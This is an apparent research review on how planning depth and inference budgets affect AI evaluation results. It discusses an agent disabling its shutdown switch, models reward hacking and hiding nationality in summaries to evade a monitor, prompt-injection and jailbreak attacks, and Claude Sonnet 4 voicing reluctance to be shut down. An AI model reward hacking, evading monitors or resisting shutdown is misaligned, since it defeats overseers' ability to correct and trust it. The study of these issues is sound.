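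A limit on planning depth gives less protection if the agent can disable the shutdown switch at any time. An agent that looks only three steps ahead and replans after every action will then disable the switch at the last step before the shutdown, when working earns one point and disabling the switch leads to two points. The shallow agent tampers later than the deep one, and an evaluator who watched only the first few steps would see no difference between them.

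Deep search alone is not enough to create this risk. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and MuZero as planners, but AlphaGo's model covers only the Go board, so even a search a thousand moves deep would not include the possibility of being switched off. The system must also use its plans to choose its own actions, which a language model does not do merely by writing an excellent business plan on request. If the deep lines that general-purpose models write have little effect on their choices, as Chen and colleagues concluded from four-in-a-row, then longer lines in a reasoning trace add less to this risk than they seem to.

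The concern is greater for systems whose planning depth a user can increase by changing a single number. A program that behaved well in every test might find a harmful plan just beyond the depth at which it was tested, and there would have been no retraining to prompt a new evaluation. Systems that learn from their own simulations pose a different danger, because their behaviour can change while every setting stays the same. In most language models, the closest equivalent to a depth setting is the reasoning effort.

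### Harmful behaviour without lookahead

An agent can also learn harmful behaviour in training and repeat it without looking ahead. In the shutdown example, a policy network that has learned to disable the switch can do so without any lookahead, and an agent whose value function correctly predicts the points it would earn after disabling the switch needs only one step of lookahead.

Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulation. The agents learned to take control of blocks and ramps, fixing them in place, although they earned rewards only for hiding or for finding the other team. Carlsmith treats this as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources but says it is unclear how much planning was involved. The agents may simply have learned that controlling the blocks tends to lead to reward.

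This reply weakens the link between planning depth and danger but does not remove it. A learned habit is most likely to appear in situations that resemble training, whereas a planner with a good world model can find a route to power it has never taken. Carlsmith thinks the argument is strongest if systems develop something like planning. Evaluators need different tests for learned habits and for planning, and a system with a planning depth of zero can still fail both.

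### Limiting the horizon of the training reward

One way to keep training from teaching a harmful plan is to limit how far ahead the training reward reaches. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The method is mainly meant for multi-step hacks, where an early action that looks harmless sets up a later one.

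Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an approval score:

ordinary training: r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

MONA: r₀ + approval

The approval score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without observing its consequences. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Training does not reward an early step that is useful only for a hack the overseer did not foresee.

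Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on two tasks with two steps each. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

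In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply. The same change had no effect on the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

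The third test varied the horizon. An agent in a small grid world earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but they still found one at which it did the task without cheating.

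This experiment comes closest to a test of planning depth. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon used in training, but they computed the agent's policy by value iteration, which performs one backup for each step of the horizon. Efroni and colleagues describe an equivalence which implies that an agent searching an exact model to the same horizon, with the same rewards and approval, would choose the same actions. So looking further ahead does lead to tampering in this grid world. The researchers built the loophole into the environment, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would arise elsewhere.

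After training with MONA, a model can still plan many steps ahead in its reasoning trace, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it might pursue a hack that training never rewarded. The method also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It may reduce performance too, because an overseer would not have approved of some strong moves, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, until their consequences became clear. The researchers do not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

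The approval must also stay independent of outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish each application and based the approval on that model's decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because the frozen model responded to the hidden signal.

### More reasoning against adversarial attacks

Deliberation can also protect a system from people who try to manipulate it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They asked two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, for different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded, without training the models to resist the attacks. The study varied inference compute but did not control planning depth.

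In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The block might contain many examples in which the answer was always 42. Attacks with longer blocks succeeded more often, but for any given length, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Attacks hidden in web pages mostly followed the same pattern. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack's success rate first rose with compute and then fell. The researchers think it rose at first because a model with very little compute could not carry out the attacker's instructions.

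Extra reasoning helped less where the rules were ambiguous. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to rephrase a harmful request, and extra reasoning made little difference. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information that could be used for good or harm. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering such a request may not break the rules, so the grader may have counted some acceptable answers as failures.

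The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview without telling them which of five compute levels they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Compute level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
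| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The model took about twice as many attempts to break at the highest compute level as at the lowest, but the three levels in between did not differ clearly. The transfer rates may exaggerate the benefit of compute, because each level was tested on a different set of prompts. The lowest level was tested only on prompts that had broken higher levels, and the highest only on prompts that had broken lower ones.

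More reasoning could help in these tests even if the model doesn't look ahead. In one trace from the arithmetic task, o1 works out that the attacker's text falls inside the block it should ignore, and then does the multiplication. This reasoning checks which instructions apply without predicting what an action will lead to.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable. They also found that, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model used the most compute than in typical cases. This is consistent with the main result, because a model may reason for longer when an attack has already confused it.

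### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy or changes stated preferences

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. They varied the number of reasoning tokens but did not set the planning depth. In the controlled tests, they set a token budget or an effort level. In the natural tests, they drew five responses to each question and ranked them by length.

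One task asks how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange, but adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code to the question. The answer is always two. When the distractors were probabilities, Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning but fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In the natural tests with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. In their reasoning traces, models repeatedly returned to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy improved at higher effort levels when the distractor was code.

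The controlled tests are better evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors. In the natural tests, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, just as o1 may have reasoned longest when an attack was already working. DeepSeek R1's steep fall did not appear in the controlled tests.

The declines also depended on the task. The researchers designed their questions to provoke this failure, and the same models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer. When predicting grades, some models shifted towards misleading features during long reasoning, but worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs via Reasoning Process Rewards* (2025), which measured accuracy but not safety, reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning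 before training, but improved with longer reasoning after training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning steps.

In a summary of their study, Gema and colleagues report that the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. Without reasoning, the model tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation, but with a large reasoning budget it often expressed reluctance to lose the ability to help people.

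That change is large enough to matter to an evaluator who tests only one reasoning length. However, most models stayed stable on the safety questions, and the researchers focused on self-preservation because it showed a clear trend. Since they picked that trend from 15 sets of questions and several models, it is more likely to be partly chance than if they had chosen in advance to look for it. The questions also measure stated preferences, and the model had no opportunity to resist a shutdown. It could express more reluctance after longer introspection without simulating any consequences, so the result does not test Carlsmith's argument.

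Both this study and the one on adversarial attacks used models that developers have since replaced. Their figures may not hold for current systems, which were trained differently in how to reason and when to stop.

### Search budgets and a weakness in Go programs

Go programs offer a cleaner way to vary deliberation because their search budget is an explicit setting. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network while choosing its moves. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captures, but it loses to amateur players.

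The researchers varied KataGo's search budget, measured in visits (the number of simulations per move), while the adversary's stayed at 600.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search reduced KataGo's weakness but did not remove it, even with enough search to take a powerful home computer over an hour per move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before its ring of stones was captured.

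The number of visits does not measure how many moves ahead KataGo searches. With 200 legal moves per turn, searching every line three moves ahead would take eight million visits. KataGo searches much further along a few promising lines, but the network that chooses and scores those lines evaluates these rings incorrectly. Extra visits may therefore go to the wrong lines, and the results cannot show whether KataGo failed because it searched too few moves ahead, considered too few moves, or incorrectly scored the positions it reached.

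In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, the researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each.

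| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack in training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The benefit of search depends heavily on the attack, as the two adversaries trained against the nine-round version show. Eight times as much search almost eliminated one adversary's wins, but the other still won 42% of games at sixteen times that budget. An evaluator who tested only the first adversary would have concluded that more search had solved the problem.

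### Testing whether foresight causes harm

The experiments on language models and Go programs don't support any claim about planning depth alone, because none of them set how many steps the system looked ahead. A direct test could use a simulated task like the shutdown example, in which the agent has one chance to tamper and benefits only after a known number of steps. The evaluator would increase only the depth. If foresight causes the tampering, the agent should start tampering when its search is deep enough to reach the benefit, and that depth should increase when the evaluator delays the benefit. If the agent tampers just as often at a depth of zero, it probably learned to do so in training.

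With a language model, the evaluator would also have to check that the written lookahead affects the choice. The resampling test suggested for four-in-a-row would work here too. The evaluator would compare how often the model tampers in continuations that mention the benefit of tampering and in continuations that don't. A difference would suggest that foresight plays a part, although the model may also be more likely to mention the benefit when it already leans towards tampering.

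## What evaluations miss when they fix the inference budget

Most published evaluations of language models set one limit on inference compute and report one score. A model that fails under that limit may lack the ability, or it may have run out of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much the limit affects scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much more compute than many evaluations allow and recorded how many tokens each success took.

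### How AISI varied the budget

The main experiment tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. In TerminalBench, an agent carries out tasks on the command line, and in SWE-Bench Pro it fixes problems in real software. FrontierMath consists of expert-level math problems, and Humanity's Last Exam of hard questions from many academic fields. HealthBench scores medical answers against criteria written by doctors. The researchers also reused results from two of AISI's cybersecurity tests, for a total of twelve models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven.

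Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition. Each attempt had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which covered both what the model read and what it wrote. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

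In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The cybersecurity tests used only the first condition.

### How the cumulative curve works

For each attempt i, McFadyen and colleagues recorded the best score it ever reached, s_i, and the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, κ_i. The curve for N attempts is then

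S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

curve(t) = (1/N) · Σ S_i(t)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. Three produce a correct answer, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and two never do. The success rate is 20% with a budget of 0.4 million tokens per attempt, 40% with 2 million and 60% with 6 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at one million tokens would report a success rate of 20%.

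This curve can never fall, because an attempt keeps its credit for a correct answer even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The method therefore cannot detect the kind of harm that Gema and colleagues found, where longer reasoning led models to worse answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the condition without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

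The low end of the curve also needs careful reading, because the researchers took it from long attempts instead of running separate short ones. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, points out in a review of capability metrics that the two methods agree only if an agent's actions don't depend on the budget it is given. An agent told it has one million tokens may answer sooner than it would in a longer attempt, so the curve could understate what it would achieve at that budget.

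### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table compares performance at the budget typical of published evaluations with performance at the largest budget tested. Gains are in percentage points, averaged across the six models, and the figures after ± show the spread.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
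| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The variation in each of the two large gains is almost as large as the gain itself. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain because the test used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain amounts to fewer than one and a half problems.

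The rows are also hard to compare, because the budgets grew by very different factors. HealthBench was run with over 600 times its usual budget and scores barely changed, which is good evidence that more tokens don't help there with this kind of agent. TerminalBench was run with only 1.4 times the top of its usual range, but that range starts at about 0.9 million tokens, and an evaluator near the bottom would miss much more than one near the top. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this research, reports that going from one to ten million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

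McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve was still rising at the largest budget. They counted a curve as rising if, over the last doubling of tokens, it gained at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase. All six models met this standard on TerminalBench, but it is a low standard, since a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough.

### What the extra tokens paid for

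A larger budget in this study allowed more calls to the model, so the agent could run more commands, read the results, fix mistakes and submit further answers. Each call was limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens whatever the total budget, so the models could not think longer before each action. An agent that never looked more than one step ahead could still gain from the extra calls, so the rising curves are not evidence of greater planning depth.

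Some of the benefit came from letting models answer again. Between the first submission and the best level reached, success rose by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, about 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise was 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they did not. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions so that models couldn't try every option.

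Many attempts ended long before the tokens ran out. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, 34.5% used the whole budget. A flattening curve may therefore mean that the model could not produce a new answer, or that the stopping rule ended the attempt before it did.

Longer tasks also use more tokens because they require more output. A large program takes more tokens to write than a small one, however little the agent deliberates. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this alone should make token use rise roughly in proportion to task length. High token use on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the agent planned far ahead.

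### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend a budget on one long attempt or divide it among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by computing pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k independent attempts when each gets 1/k of the total. The table gives results at the largest budget for each benchmark. The last column shows the total budget at which ten short attempts begin to do better than one long one.

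| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Short attempts pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

Dividing the budget among several attempts helped much more on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers without using tools, than on the other three benchmarks. In those three, the agent works in an environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions, and it needs a fairly long attempt to make progress. If the budget is split into ten attempts and each stops halfway through a software repair, none of them completes the repair.

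The HealthBench gain is probably inflated. For this comparison, an answer counted as correct if a language model judge gave it at least about 0.38 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Measured against two stronger judges, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24. Under pass@k, only one attempt has to reach the threshold, so errors in the model's favour count for more. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high, but that would apply to an average, not to pass@k. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a model whose answers all deserve 0.20 has a 23% chance of passing with one attempt and a 92% chance with ten. The real effect is smaller because the judge's errors tended to cluster on particular questions. The Humanity's Last Exam result is more reliable because the judge almost never accepted a wrong answer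 there.

On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget among shorter attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The researchers conclude that newer models often make better use of a long attempt. The trend is suggestive, but with only six models, none of the five correlations is statistically significant on its own at the 5% level.

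The researchers describe this as a choice between depth and width. "Depth" here means the length of an attempt, including everything the agent does and observes. A long attempt may contain hundreds of actions, each chosen with little or no lookahead.

### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

Some of the clearest gains appeared in AISI's cybersecurity tests. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a system or decode data to find a hidden string. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only with a budget of at least ten million tokens, and some of those needed up to 50 million. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

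The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network. The agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines, to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model finished the chain with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a smaller budget would have reported that none of them could do it.

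The budget also changes how fast capabilities appear to improve. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on the capture-the-flag suite, this horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

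AISI explains this using the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 cyber and software tasks. The tokens needed rose with human working time, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The fitted exponent was between 0.7 and 1.0, which means a task 40 times as long needs 13 to 40 times as many tokens. AISI also states that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. That is a much steeper rise than the fit implies for a 40-hour working week, so the figure for week-long tasks should be treated with caution.

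Newer models did better partly because they solved harder tasks and partly because they succeeded more consistently. But they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### The case for performance-against-compute curves

METR considers a single number sufficient if a score stops rising at a modest budget. When the score keeps rising, the number depends on the budget at which the evaluator stopped. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Brown argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. He proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve against compute, and that developers update their benchmarks and safety frameworks to reflect realistic use at high compute.

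The ranking of two models can change with the inference budget. Suppose model X scores 50% at one million tokens and 55% at ten million, while model Y scores 45% and 70%. A test at one million tokens ranks X first, although Y is more capable for anyone willing to pay for ten million. McFadyen and colleagues add that both ends of the curve of score against budget matter for safety. The high end indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low end indicates what someone with little money could do.

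In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti argues that safety evaluations should consider what attackers could achieve with much larger inference budgets than evaluators can afford. A model that looks safe in a limited test may become unsafe when attackers use more compute, for example by generating many versions of a prompt or using other models to improve their attacks.

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a model's safeguards, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing none succeed. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99%.

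Projections of this kind can be too high or too low. They can be too high because attempts are rarely independent, and extra ones add little when the same obstacle defeats them all, as in the scenes where the robot policy that Yuan and colleagues tested failed every run. In The Last Ones, a projection could be too low, because the completion rate is zero at every budget below 30 million tokens, and an evaluator who extrapolated from it would predict zero at 100 million too. The number of steps each agent completed, out of 32, would be a better basis for the projection. AISI is developing methods to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but considers it an open question how well this can work.

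### Cost, realism and feedback

Curves are expensive to measure. On TerminalBench, 86 tasks with ten attempts each and a limit of ten million tokens per attempt could use up to 8.6 billion tokens per model. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), rising compute costs are already putting pressure on the researchers who test new models, and some say they get far less time before release than they used to. Evaluators who spend money on the high end of one curve have less left to test for other dangers.

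Plotting the curves with the usual logarithmic compute axis can also hide how much compute the gains require. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about an OpenAI chart in which accuracy climbs steadily with compute. Each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute, so if every tenfold increase adds ten percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as much compute.

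Depending on the task, high-budget results may describe a system that nobody would pay to run. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for an earlier evaluation on The Last Ones, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. That is far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost, and falling prices would make such runs cheaper still. But $80 would be far too much to spend on a routine medical question, where extra tokens hardly improve the answer anyway.

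METR reviews several measures that combine cost and performance. One, called cost-of-pass, divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. At $10 per attempt and a 20% success rate, a correct answer costs $50 on average. An evaluator can compare that figure with the cost of hiring a person, but the calculation holds only if someone can recognise a correct answer.

Real users often can't check whether an answer is correct. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so correctness feedback is fairly realistic for software and cyber tasks. A patient who asks a medical question gets no such feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Even the second figure is generous, because it counts an attempt as correct if it found the right answer and then abandoned it. The gains from ten short attempts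 also depend on someone always being able to pick out the correct one. In a small pilot, a language model acting as the selector recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

### How much elicitation is enough

A larger budget is only one part of elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple agent program for every model and regard their results as a conservative lower bound. An evaluator could also write better tools, tune the prompts for each benchmark, or fine-tune the model for the task. Each of these might reveal more capability, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

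Participants in a forum discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* disagree about what companies can reasonably do. One notes that the most capable version of a model does not exist at release, because other people later build better tools around it. Another generally agrees but replies that companies sometimes have specialised internal versions and don't appear to test those either. Expecting companies to test versions they already have is much more modest than expecting them to anticipate every future improvement.

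AISI is working on a practical stopping rule for compute, which it calls a minimum informative budget. The evaluator raises the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. This avoids paying for tokens that don't change the result, but the evaluator could stop too early on a task like The Last Ones, where completions appear only after a long stretch without any.

The choice of inference budget matters for frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols that leading AI companies adopt to keep the risks of their models at an acceptable level. A company that relies on a low-budget test may judge that a model doesn't need stronger safeguards, even though a user with a larger budget could get dangerous help from it. A test with a very high budget and perfect feedback could instead lead the company to hold back a model over a risk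 that no realistic attacker could create. The budget in a safety test should therefore match that of the attacker the policy is meant to guard against.

### What developers disclose about budgets

Readers often can't tell what budget produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, model cards, announcements and leaderboards for the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 56% did not state the number of attempts per task, and 46% did not state how many answers the model could submit per attempt.

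Some documents from the leading developers also omit token limits. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 report HealthBench results without stating a token limit, and Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives none for TerminalBench. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview does state a TerminalBench limit of one million tokens per task. The omissions concern ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show how OpenAI and Google DeepMind set budgets when they test for dangerous capabilities.

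McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators state the submission rules, the feedback and the division of compute between attempts, and compare successive models over the same wide range of budgets. Those details would make scores easier to compare, but two systems with identical settings could still plan a different number of steps ahead before acting.

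## Whether evaluations should set and report planning depth

An evaluator can fix the token budget, the number of attempts and the feedback, and still not know how far ahead the system looks before each action. Evaluators could omit planning depth from their reports, include it, or vary it only to explain a failure. Published proposals mostly concern inference compute and other test settings. The case for reporting depth is inferred from the experiments on search programs and reasoning traces.

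### Three positions on reporting

Some evaluators may prefer to report total compute and leave out depth. They can count compute for almost any system without knowing how it plans, and compute is what users and attackers pay for. If looking further ahead helps, the score at a given compute budget will already reflect it.

McFadyen and colleagues come close to this position when they recommend plotting performance against compute, but they also want evaluators to report other test settings, so reporting compute alone would follow only part of their proposal. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, argues that without a disclosed and matched budget, readers can't tell whether a better method or more spending produced a gain. It recommends tests that hold the model fixed and vary only compute.

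The main reason to report depth separately is that the same number of tokens can produce a deep, narrow search or a shallow, broad one, which may lead to different actions. In the shutdown example, the agent disables its off switch on the first step only if it plans at least twelve steps ahead. A test that capped depth at ten steps would miss this behavior, and readers could not tell from the token total that a deeper search might reveal it.

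Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should ask which planning algorithm a model's decisions rely on, as well as whether it succeeds. They do not propose making depth a standard item in evaluation reports. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives evaluators the general advice to measure the components of a capability separately. An evaluator who claims to measure planning could reasonably treat depth as one such component.

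A more limited position is that researchers should vary depth only to diagnose failures. Measuring depth takes considerable resources and is often impossible, and most readers only want to know whether a system can do the task. Researchers already work roughly this way. The HaM-World and RockSample experiments varied depth to explain how planners behave, not to rate a product. The argument that depth should stay out of routine evaluations is again an inference.

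The best choice also depends on what an evaluation is for. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI distinguishes tests of whether a model has a capability, whether safeguards hold, and how systems compare. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator should try several depths. A test of safeguards should include depths an attacker could reach, and a comparison should at least disclose any difference in depth.

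### Testing the premises on three kinds of system

The case for reporting planning depth in routine evaluations depends on three premises: depth affects results in ways that compute does not capture, evaluators can set or measure it, and users or attackers can change it. If only the developer could change the depth, testing at the developer's setting would be enough.

| System | Depth matters apart from compute | Evaluators can set or measure it | Users can change it |
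|---|---|---|---|
| External search program | Yes, in several experiments | Yes, with a cap and a log | Yes, if they control the program |
| Open-weight reasoning model | Not established | Partly, from complete traces | Yes, though not precisely |
| Proprietary reasoning model | Not established | Not from outside the company | Indirectly |

Good evidence shows that planning depth affects how well external search programs perform. HaM-World did far worse on the Finger task with longer plans, even though they used more computation. In the mathematics tests by Snell and colleagues, lookahead search generally did worse than beam search at equal budgets. Greater depth hurt performance in both cases, which is as good a reason to report depth as an improvement would be.

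The evidence is much weaker for models that plan in their reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues found no effect of depth on winning at four-in-a-row, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

Evaluators can also measure depth much more easily in a search program, because they can cap it exactly and log every simulated step. But the cap applies only to the program. If the program calls a language model to score positions, that model may look further ahead in its activations.

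With an open-weight model, evaluators can extract search trees from the complete traces, as Chen and colleagues did, but cannot enforce a depth. Evaluators would also need to define a step for each kind of task. In a board game a step is a move, but in software repair it could be a command, an edit or a whole round of testing.

For most proprietary models, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, and counting planning depth from the summary would probably give too low a figure. The effort setting is a poor substitute. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents, notes that OpenAI does not disclose the token budgets behind its reasoning settings. Developers have the complete traces, so they could measure depth and publish the result.

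Users can change depth in all three kinds of system. Anyone who runs a search program can raise its depth cap, and anyone with a model's weights can train it to write longer lookahead. A customer of a proprietary model can choose a higher effort setting or build a search program that calls the model at every step, as Wang and colleagues did when they ran FLARE with GPT-4o. Evaluators can build the same kind of program, so they can test the effect of added search even on a proprietary model.

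All three premises therefore hold for external search programs, including those built around proprietary models. The first premise remains unproven for planning depth inside a reasoning trace, and outsiders often cannot measure that depth.

### What equal token cost means

To separate the effect of planning depth from that of compute, an evaluator has to compare settings that cost the same. Equal token counts don't ensure this, because tokens differ in price. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, gives each run a budget of 5 million weighted tokens. An output token counts twice as much as an uncached input token, and a cached input token, which the system has already processed, counts one-tenth as much as an uncached one.

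Suppose one run uses 2 million cached input tokens, 200,000 uncached ones and 100,000 output tokens, for a raw total of 2.3 million and a weighted total of 600,000. Another run uses 100,000 cached input tokens, 500,000 uncached ones and 500,000 output tokens, for a raw total of 1.1 million and a weighted total of 1.51 million. The first run's raw total is about twice the second's, but its weighted total is less than half as large.

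Some harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, do not record enough detail for this calculation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), which compares harnesses, could separate input from output tokens for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, but not for Goose, which recorded only a total. An evaluator should check that a harness records both counts before promising a comparison at equal cost.

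### A worked design with invented numbers

The numbers in the following example are invented. A search program calls a language model to plan its actions. Each attempt at a task takes ten decisions, and the agent plans again after every action. The program can use up to 960,000 weighted tokens per task, and each simulated step uses 500.

The evaluator tests all eight combinations of depth cap (two or six steps), breadth (two or four first actions), and attempts per task (one or four). When there are four attempts, the same automatic scorer picks one, using negligible compute.

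A single attempt can use 96,000 tokens on each decision, enough for 192 simulated steps. At a depth of two, that allows 96 simulated paths, or 48 for each of two first actions. At a depth of six, it allows 32 paths, or 16 per action. With four attempts, each attempt has a quarter as many tokens, steps and paths per decision.

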